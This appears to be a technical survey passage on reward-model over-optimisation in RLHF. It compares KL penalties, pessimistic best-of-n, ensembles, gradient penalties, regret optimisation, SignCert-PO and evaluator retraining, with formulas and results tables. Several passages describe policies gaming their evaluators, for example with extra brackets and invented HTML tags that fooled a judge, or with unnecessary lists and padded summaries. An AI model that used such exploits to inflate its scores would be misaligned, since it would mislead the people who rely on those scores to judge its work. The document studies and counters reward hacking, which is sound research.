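Behaviour-supported policy optimisation changes PPO's value network, which predicts the final score of an unfinished response. The network learns to predict the lowest possible value whenever the latest token is unsupported. This makes the token's advantage strongly negative, so PPO makes the token less likely. The training rule for supported tokens stays the same, whereas a KL penalty lowers the reward for every departure from the starting model, good or bad.

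Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this method keeps raising the policy's proxy score until it is the highest that any policy using only supported tokens can reach. The evaluator was still wrong about almost a quarter of the supported pairs, and the method does nothing to stop a policy from exploiting those errors. For instance, a padded response or an unnecessary list may contain no unusual tokens.

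The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold evaluator and proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With all three proxies, the new method's gold score rose throughout training and finished above those of five alternatives, two of which used ensembles. KL-penalised policies began to over-optimise at smaller divergences than the new method reached without over-optimising. This is good evidence that a policy's distance from the starting model poorly predicts whether the proxy is still accurate.

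Another alternative capped the proxy score at a level where over-optimisation had begun in earlier runs. The proxy score stayed near the cap, but the gold score kept changing, so holding the proxy score steady doesn't guarantee stable quality.

Nobody has shown that the method works with human judges. Dai and colleagues also point out that a prompt unlike any in the evaluator's training data may have no supported responses, in which case there is no safe response to steer the policy towards.

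### Best-of-n with pessimism

Best-of-n has no penalty, so n has to do two jobs. A larger n makes it more likely that the sample contains an excellent response, but also that it contains a bad one with a very high score. Huang and colleagues work out what this costs for a single prompt, with scores between 0 and 1. Let ε be the evaluator's typical (root-mean-square) error on the starting model's responses. Leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of a good target policy by at most

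C ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

C is the target policy's chi-squared divergence from the starting model, plus one. It is large if the target policy often gives responses that the starting model rarely gives.

The first term is the loss from not finding a good response, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from the evaluator's errors. Best-of-n can multiply the average squared error by at most n, and so the typical error by at most √n. If ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.04 for 16 samples, 0.32 for 1,000, and 1 (the entire range of scores) for 10,000. The formula gives an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate.

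Choosing n well only partly limits the possible shortfall. If ε is 0.01 and C is 10, the formula is lowest when n is about 440, but the shortfall could still be roughly 0.31. The best guarantee any method could give is roughly 0.03 (again without constant factors).

Their alternative replaces "take the highest score" with a lottery that favours high scores. It first samples a batch of responses, scores them, and finds the threshold λ at which the weights

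max(0, (score − λ)/β)

average 1. It then goes through responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra sample.

For the four scores used earlier to illustrate an update step (3.1, 2.4, 2.0 and 0.5), β = 0.5 gives a threshold of 1.83 and weights of 2.53, 1.13, 0.33 and 0. The procedure would therefore return the first response about 63% of the time, the second 28%, the third 8% and the fourth never. Best-of-4 would always return the first, even if its score were a mistake.

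This procedure approximates the policy that maximises the proxy score minus a chi-squared penalty, just as the exponential formula gives the optimum for a KL penalty. The weights grow linearly with the score, so errors do much less damage. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely, however many samples the developer draws. A KL penalty with the same β allows a factor of up to 22,000.

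In Gans's example, the best chi-squared penalty gives a true score of 0.88, slightly above the 0.86 of the best KL penalty. The two differ more in how far they can be weakened before the policy becomes worse than the starting model. This happens when the KL penalty is about four times weaker than its best value, but the chi-squared penalty has to be about fifty times weaker than its own.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the lottery matches the best possible guarantee up to constant factors. Once n is large enough, extra samples can't push performance below that guarantee. But the right β depends on ε and C, which developers rarely know.

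They tested the method on mathematics and science questions with known answers. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the school mathematics set GSM8K, relative to giving a single answer. Both methods could use 8,192 samples. The table lists the evaluators from smallest to largest.

| Evaluator | Best-of-n | Pessimistic lottery |
|---|---|---|
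| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The lottery turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest evaluator but gave up about ten points with the strongest, so pessimism hurts performance when the evaluator is reliable. The comparison also favours the lottery, because the researchers chose the best-performing β but kept n fixed at 8,192. Many of the differences in their other tests were not statistically significant, and best-of-n did about as well when they tuned n. They suggest that right-or-wrong questions are an easy case for best-of-n, and that tasks such as judging whole proofs might show a clearer difference between the methods.

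### Resetting the reference model

A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model even when that model is poor. Some developers therefore replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time and measure the divergence from this new reference.

In theory, using each round's optimised policy as the reference for the next should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(score/β), and a second round from the new reference multiplies them by the same factor again. After *i* rounds the total factor is e^(*i* × score/β), the same as for a single round with a penalty of β/*i*.

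Ackermann and colleagues found that resets nevertheless did better. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often an 8-billion-parameter gold evaluator preferred the policy's summary to the reference one.

| Policy | Starting model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
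| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, training with a fixed reference did not match training with resets at any of a range of β values. The benefit of resets must therefore depend on the path that training takes, not only on a weaker penalty.

Their explanation concerns the norm, or length, of the gradient that each training step follows. The norm measures how steeply the average proxy score rises in that direction. After each reset, the norm jumped and the proxy score rose quickly. Once the score levelled off, the norm fell and the evaluator became more accurate on the policy's current responses, as measured by its cross-entropy loss. Ackermann and colleagues therefore kept training for a while after the score stopped improving before they reset the reference, whereas an earlier version of the method reset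 it as soon as the score stalled.

Resets made little difference to DPO, improving its win rate by at most about two points and sometimes lowering it. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no separate evaluator with steep errors to avoid.

### Penalising the gradient instead of the distance

If a small gradient goes with an accurate evaluator, a developer could aim for one directly. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL penalty altogether and maximise

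average proxy score − γ × (norm of its gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy may then move as far as it likes, provided that it avoids places where the proxy score is very steep.

Their theoretical argument is that penalising the gradient leads training to flat peaks, where small changes to the weights barely alter the average score. At a flat peak, the policy should rarely give pairs of very similar responses with very different proxy scores. If similar responses have similar true scores, any such pair is a mistake by the evaluator, so fewer of these pairs means fewer mistakes. Suppose two similar responses never differ by more than 0.1 in true score, but 10% of the policy's pairs are similar ones whose proxy scores differ by more than 2. Their formula then implies that the evaluator's cross-entropy loss is at least 0.025 higher than a perfect evaluator's.

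The proof applies to continuous actions with normally distributed noise, such as a robot's movements, but text is discrete. Changing a single digit can also make a correct solution to a mathematics problem wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which mean that the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

Calculating the penalty exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates it. It calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, recalculates the gradient with the same sampled responses, and uses the difference to steer the update towards weights where the gradient is smaller. In one set-up, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to sample the responses.

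On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the comparisons for training the evaluators and also judged the finished policies against reference responses. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty separately.

| Method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
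| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty gave the best results at every policy size, though its lead was less than two points for the two smaller policies. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, including training the evaluator. The gradient penalty helped most when the evaluator was weak, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate evaluator.

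They also trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, once with a rule that checked the final answer and once with a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) as judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' real accuracy on test questions.

| Method | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
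| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% when a model judged its answers. Unpenalised policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the gradient penalty left the policy 12 points more accurate than the KL penalty did. The researchers repeated these runs with different random seeds only for the smaller policy, so the exact figures for the larger one are less certain.

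When the score was reliable, as in the rule-based runs, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by eight points compared with no penalty. The gradient penalty raised accuracy in both rule-based runs, partly because it stopped the policy from concentrating on the reward for correct formatting, which was an easier part of the score.

A gradient penalty can only steer a policy away from errors that form steep peaks in the proxy score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it may favour peaks that are flat but wrong. It could then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They didn't see this in their experiments and know of no proxy score that behaves this way, but some familiar biases look like plausible candidates. For example, an evaluator that gives every confident answer a similar bonus, whatever its wording, makes a broad error with no steep edges,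 so the penalty would not discourage it.

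## Allowing for the evaluator's uncertainty

Unlike methods that limit how far the policy moves or how steep the score may be, other methods estimate the evaluator's uncertainty about each score and give less weight to scores that may be wrong. Researchers call this pessimism because it assumes that a doubtful high score is probably too high.

An evaluator can err in either direction, but overrating a bad response does more harm than underrating a good one because optimisation selects for high scores. The policy learns to give the overrated response, whereas underrating only makes it miss a chance to improve.

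### Ensembles

The oldest way to find doubtful scores is to train several evaluators and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores of such an ensemble:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score that any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

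Suppose three evaluators score two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.007 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.17 | 1.42 |

B scores higher under the mean, and A scores higher under the minimum. A also scores higher under the third rule if λ is above about 0.23. The mean isn't really pessimistic, because one member that badly overrates a response can outweigh the others. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but a good response can be rejected because a single member wrongly gives it a low score.

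Taking the minimum of the evaluators' scores works only if the developer has corrected for the arbitrary constant in each evaluator's scores. Otherwise the evaluator with the lowest constant may set the minimum for every response. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the constants don't change how it ranks the responses.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons. The members differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

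With best-of-n, there was no over-optimisation under the minimum or the variance rule, even at n = 12,500, but there was under the mean when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single evaluator of 44 million parameters.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two pessimistic rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty with a β of 0.01. With a single evaluator, stopping it took a β of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses the members disagreed on.

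Ensembles of four evaluators did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth evaluator added little. The gains held with larger evaluators and more data, so for a while ensembles looked like a fairly complete solution.

### Errors that every member shares

Within months, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) replied with *Helping or Herding?*, which tested whether five evaluators built from copies of one pretrained model differ enough to offset one another's mistakes. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five evaluators, giving 25 for every task and size.

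The 25 evaluators were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two evaluators with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Evaluators that shared their pretraining agreed more often, and they also overrated the responses that the others picked.

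An ensemble of separately pretrained members should therefore catch more errors, and it did. The researchers had the largest evaluators pick the best of several summaries, then used a still larger evaluator to compare the winners with the starting model's summaries. The winners beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time when picked by a single evaluator, 87.3% when picked by an ensemble from one pretrained model, and 90% when picked by an ensemble of separately pretrained members. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, though slightly better than the mean for small evaluators on the summaries.

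Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the ensemble members made. In the helpfulness comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained a list. After training against the ensemble, or against any of three of its five members, about 50% of the policy's responses did. Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts doubled the length of their summaries and copied twice as much from the post. When the evaluators scored factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers that they might have got wrong.

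Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal these errors because the members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data. Strong optimisation takes the policy far from that data, where they suggest all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a version of this for the mean. Suppose a developer trains the evaluator n times, with different random choices, and optimises a policy against the average score. As n grows, the policy's expected true score approaches the one it would reach with the average of all the evaluators this training could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy approaches the true optimum if that average evaluator is correct, but the optimum for the biased score if it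 is biased.

Adding members to an ensemble soon makes little difference if their errors are partly shared. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. One member's typical error is √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12. Averaging five members reduces it to √(0.25 + 0.2), or 0.67. Averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.51, and it can't fall below 0.5 however many are added.

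### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

Five evaluators take five times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three linear heads, so that a single pass produces three scores. This design reduced over-optimisation under PPO compared with a single head, in experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter evaluator and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold evaluator. But the heads share the same hidden state, so anything the network misrepresents there will probably distort all three scores.

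WARM, a method Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the evaluators' weights instead of their scores. The developer fine-tunes several evaluators from one pretrained model, averages their weights and keeps the resulting network. If the evaluators differed only in their linear heads, this network's score would be exactly the mean of their scores, because each score is linear in the head's weights. When the whole networks differ, the result only approximates that mean, and the approximation relies on the evaluators having started from the same pretrained model.

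The averaged evaluator takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but it outputs only one score, so we cannot take the minimum of several scores or penalise disagreement between them. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that work on weight averaging and other efficient ensembles has used only members with common pretraining, which they had found to be less diverse.

### Uncertainty from one evaluator

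A developer can estimate the uncertainty in a single evaluator's scores if they keep its training data. The score is a weighted sum of the entries in the final hidden state, φ, and the weights are learned from the differences in φ between preferred and rejected responses. If a new response differs from the others in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered, its score is mostly a guess.

To measure this, let *u* be the difference between the hidden states of the two responses in a comparison. Add up the matrices *uu*ᵀ over the whole dataset, plus the identity matrix, and call the total M. The uncertainty in the score gap between two responses whose hidden states differ by *v* is then proportional to

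√(*v*ᵀ M⁻¹ *v*).

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, and in each of 99 comparisons the two responses differed by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second. M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is 0.1 for a new pair that differs by 1 in the first entry only, and 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in the second entry only.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) builds on this idea with a method called AdvPO. AdvPO treats head weights as plausible if they are close enough to the trained ones, as measured by M, and trains the policy against a pessimistic choice among them. On Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, it reduced over-optimisation without the extra computing resources an ensemble needs. The paper used only the last layer and didn't test models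 of around 70 billion parameters.

This uncertainty comes only from the limited number of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues object that it leaves out any doubt about the hidden states, which come from pretraining. It also leaves out the labelers' mistakes. If labelers prefer confident falsehoods in thousands of comparisons, M will indicate plenty of evidence in that direction, and the pessimistic score will be almost as wrong as the ordinary one.

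### Robust objectives and regret

AdvPO is an example of distributionally robust optimisation, in which a developer defines a set of plausible evaluators and looks for the policy whose worst-case score across them is highest. If the set is too large, the resulting policy barely improves on anything. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the usual worst case is also the wrong thing to guard against.

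The method starts from a distribution over possible scoring functions and allows any other distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance δ, which measures how far probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Only average scores affect the result, so for each prompt the allowed set reduces to every list of scores whose absolute differences from the proxy scores sum to at most δ.

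For a given policy, the worst list takes the whole of δ off the response that the policy gives most often. The worst-case average score is therefore

average proxy score − δ × (probability of the most likely response).

The penalty is the same whether the evaluator scores that response highest or lowest, so the method pushes the policy to spread probability across different responses.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet minimise regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's average score and the score of the best policy for the same list. A list that makes every policy look bad does no harm by this standard, because no other choice would have done better. The worst-case regret is

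δ + max over responses of (proxy score − δ × probability) − average proxy score.

Take three responses with proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and let δ be 2.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Worst-case average | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average proxy score | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best worst-case average | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

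The usual robust policy gives the top two responses equally often, although the evaluator scores the first one point higher. The regret policy gives the first more often. In general, the regret policy assigns some probability to the top response's closest competitors and the rest to the top response, and it includes more competitors as δ grows.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator ranks all the responses correctly, the regret policy's true score is at least as high as the usual robust policy's. Both policies are cautious, however, and with a correct ranking, always giving the top response would be better than either.

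For training, they turn the regret formula into a bonus that goes mostly to responses with high proxy scores and low probabilities, and otherwise leave GRPO unchanged. They increase δ as the policy moves away from its starting model. In their test, they trained a half-billion-parameter policy against a small DeBERTa evaluator and used a larger DeBERTa as the gold evaluator. The regret method's gold score peaked 1.43 points above the starting model's, compared with 1.27 for plain GRPO, 1.20 for plain PPO, 1.00 for an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement, and 0.79 for the usual robust method.

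So most of the cautious methods did worse than using no caution. The comparison is a little unfair to them because it uses each method's peak, which a developer couldn't identify without gold scores, and doesn't count the benefit of avoiding a later collapse. The regret method's result also depends partly on its details, since a version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response peaked at 1.17, below plain GRPO. The researchers also used gold scores to set the initial δ and tune other settings.

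### Keeping the sign of the advantage

Ono and colleagues identify a different problem with using a single worst case. When the evaluator has a linear head and the set of plausible weights is a ball around the head's weights, the worst case adds one correction to the policy's update. That correction doesn't depend on which scores are reliable, so it can't weaken only the unreliable parts of the update.

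Their method, SignCert-PO, targets advantages with the wrong sign, which they blame for much over-optimisation. For each response, it calculates how much the evaluator's head would have to change to flip the advantage's sign.

Let *h* be a response's final hidden state and *h̄* the average over the group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage A is the head's weights multiplied by *h* − *h̄*. If the weights change by a vector of length ε, the advantage can change by at most ε‖*h* − *h̄*‖, where ‖*h* − *h̄*‖ is the response's distance from the group average. The sign is therefore safe against any change smaller than

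Δ = |A| / ‖*h* − *h̄*‖.

This is the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small if the response scored close to the average or if its hidden state is unlike those of the other responses.

A training step then goes as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt (eight in most of the tests), score them and subtract the group's mean score.
2. Compute Δ for every response in the batch.
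3. Set ε at a chosen quantile of these radii. At a quantile of 0.4, for example, 40% of the responses have a radius below ε.
4. Multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ and update the policy as usual.

The new advantage is the worst that any change of size ε could produce. The next table shows the calculation for one group, using invented numbers and ε = 0.25.

| Response | Advantage | Distance from average | Radius Δ | Weight | New advantage |
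|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | +0.20 |
| 2 | +0.6 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.20 | −0.25 | +0.08 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | −1.00 |

The first response had twice the advantage of the second, but its hidden state is so unusual that its advantage is slightly smaller after weighting. The third response's advantage changes sign. Ono and colleagues don't cut negative weights off at zero, so at a quantile of 0.4 the method reverses the sign of the advantage for 40% of the responses in a batch.

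They consider changes only to the head because computing the effect of changing the whole network, one response at a time, quickly ran out of memory. This shortcut seems reasonable, since when they added noise to all of the evaluator's weights, the rank correlation between Δ and how often the sign stayed the same was 0.72. The sign also matched the gold evaluator's more often for responses with larger radii. The method needs neither extra evaluators nor the evaluator's training data. A training step took 7.47 seconds, compared with 7.54 for plain training and 10.93 for AdvPO.

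Most of the benefit comes from giving less weight to responses with small advantages. On Reddit summaries, the policy won 21.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries after plain training, 54.3% when responses were weighted only by the size of their advantage, and 60.0% with the full method.

### A head-to-head comparison

Ono and colleagues also tested the main competing methods in the same set-up. The table gives the share of responses that the gold evaluator preferred to a reference response at the end of training. Plain training is Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty. The ensemble has three members and a penalty for disagreement. Behaviour-supported optimisation, Dai and colleagues' method, discourages tokens that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

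| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Behaviour-supported | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
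| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO comes first in five of the six columns, but only two of those wins are large. In the sixth, behaviour-supported optimisation beats it by 12 points, and plain training does about as well. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, its lead over the next method is one or two points, which is within the variation between runs. Its advantage also seems to shrink as models grow. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, SignCert-PO reached 89.0% and plain training 87.3%, in one run each.

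The ensemble did worse than plain training on all four summary tests, and with Pythia 1B it did worse than the starting model. Its members there had only 410 million parameters each, to keep the total size comparable, but three members of a billion parameters did no better (5.9%). One of the ensemble's summaries, of a teenager's post about letting a girl down gently, consisted largely of the word "help". The poor summary results are hard to reconcile with those of Coste and colleagues, who used five members, different data and a different gold evaluator. On the instruction-following tests, the ensemble beat plain training.

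Part of SignCert-PO's lead over plain training comes from measuring both at the end of training. In the Pythia 1B test, plain training peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. A developer who could stop each run at its peak would gain about six points from SignCert-PO, rather than the 39 measured at the end. But finding the peak requires a good estimate of the true score, which the developer doesn't need if the method holds its gains.

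SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With β at 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both methods. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than plain training. It also kept the evaluator's accuracy on the policy's own responses at around 60%, while under plain training accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance.

No people judged any of these responses. When the researchers used Gemma 3, an unrelated language model, to compare the Pythia 1B summaries with the references, the methods ranked in the same order, but SignCert-PO's win rate was 43.7% instead of 60.0%.

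A larger problem is that Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. They tried six quantiles for SignCert-PO. With Pythia 1B, a quantile of 0.1 gave a gold win rate of 20.3%, no better than plain training, while 0.4 gave 60.0%. With Qwen 1.5B, 0.1 was the best setting, and 0.4 scored six points lower. A developer who has only the proxy score could not tell which quantile to use.

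The right setting also depends on the evaluator. The Pythia evaluator in the main comparison learned from about 116,000 comparisons. When the researchers trained it on 2.3 million, it overfitted. Plain training then reached 64.1%, and SignCert-PO did worse than that at all six quantiles, reaching at most 56.1%.

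## Retraining or changing the evaluator

Penalties and pessimism keep a policy away from responses the evaluator may misjudge, including any good ones. A developer can instead try to make the evaluator accurate on more of the policy's responses. The most direct way is to have people compare the current policy's responses, train a new evaluator on their choices, and continue optimising against it.

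### What fresh comparisons should add

Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their reinforcement learning law, in which a policy at distance *d* from its starting model (the square root of the KL divergence) has gained *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) in true score. Suppose a developer splits the same distance into *k* equal rounds, with a new evaluator for each. One round covers *d*/*k* and gains

(*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* ln(*d*/*k*)).

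Adding up *k* such rounds, and writing ln(*d*/*k*) as ln *d* − ln *k*, gives

R = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d* + *b* ln *k*).

Retraining therefore adds *b d* ln *k* to the true score. With the invented coefficients used earlier for this law (*a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2), the policy's gain under a single evaluator peaks at 0.90, when *d* = 4.5. Covering that distance in two rounds would raise the gain to 1.52, in four rounds to 2.14, and in eight to 2.76. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.62 but needs twice as many batches of comparisons. Retraining doesn't change the *a* term, so it doesn't reduce the selection for noise that Gao and colleagues associate with that term.

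The derivation assumes that *a* and *b* are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. It can't hold for very large *k*, because the predicted gain has no upper limit and each round would cover a tiny distance, where the law is known to be wrong. It also implies, implausibly, that if every round ran to its own peak, each new evaluator would add as much gain as the first.

### Four rounds in practice

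Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter evaluators and a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator. In each round, they added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Their results bear on the assumptions behind the *b d* ln *k* formula, although they didn't fit the formula itself.

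Retraining reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round they stayed positive at that distance, however the researchers combined the comparisons, as long as each round began from the starting model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, so the coefficients evidently change. But the improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

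Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Training only on the newest batch, or on a sample of the same size drawn from all the batches, worked less well. Part of this advantage came from having more data. The first evaluator learned from about 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that evaluators learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. But evaluators trained only on the newest batch also beat the first-round evaluator, which had just as much data, so the choice of responses to compare also matters.

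The results depended heavily on where the policy started each round. The formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, but this worked badly in the experiments. These policies over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Long optimisation had also made their responses less varied. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady progress, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Going back to the starting model every time was most reliable, although it discards what the last policy learned and limits how much any policy can improve.

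This was a severe test of continuing a policy rather than restarting it, because every round ran for a fixed number of steps with a very weak KL penalty. A developer who stopped each round before its peak might do better, and Wolf and colleagues emphasise early stopping for policies that don't restart.

At this size, averaging the scores or weights of evaluators from different rounds was little better than using the newest evaluator alone. By the fourth round, ensembles of 160-million-parameter evaluators performed almost as well as an evaluator trained on the pooled data.

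Each four-round run with these small models took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and training an evaluator on pooled data takes longer every round. With human judges, new comparisons would be the main expense. New labels also repeat any mistakes the labelers consistently make.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of this benefit without new labels. They start from the fact that an evaluator with limited flexibility can't be accurate everywhere, just as a straight line fitted to a curve is accurate where most of the data lie and wrong elsewhere. An evaluator trained on the starting model's responses fits those responses best, and even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't shift the fit towards the responses the policy now produces.

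The remedy, importance weighting, counts each comparison according to how likely the current policy would be to produce it. For a pair of responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, the weight is

*w* = [π(*y*₁) π(*y*₂)] / [π₀(*y*₁) π₀(*y*₂)].

If the policy has become three times as likely to give one response and half as likely to give the other, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. With these weights, the average loss on the old data equals, in expectation, the loss on comparisons of the current policy's responses. The researchers train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the evaluator with the new weights, move the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy, and repeat.

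The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold evaluator preferred the policy's response over a reference response. Plain training used GRPO for the largest policy and PPO for the others.

| Policy and task | Plain training | DPO | Reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
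| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, instructions | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and small on instructions, though only the first row averages several runs. The weights probably don't account for most of the gains. True importance weights for whole responses vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001. This makes them nearly equal, and a comparison with a weight of a million then counts at most 1.4% more than one with a weight of 1.

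The paper's own ablation supports this. In one run with Pythia 1B, plain PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting the KL reference while keeping the original evaluator raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also retrains the evaluator, reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Retraining therefore added perhaps one to four points, and the rest of the gain came from resetting the reference, which also helped by itself in the reset experiments described earlier.

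The method needs no new labels or responses, but the developer has to train an evaluator for each stage and know how probable every response in the data was under the starting model. The second requirement rules out most public datasets, because they mix responses from many models. Weighting also can't supply missing comparisons. A response that the starting model gives once in a million times will probably not appear among 100,000 comparisons.

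### An evaluator that reads the policy's hidden states

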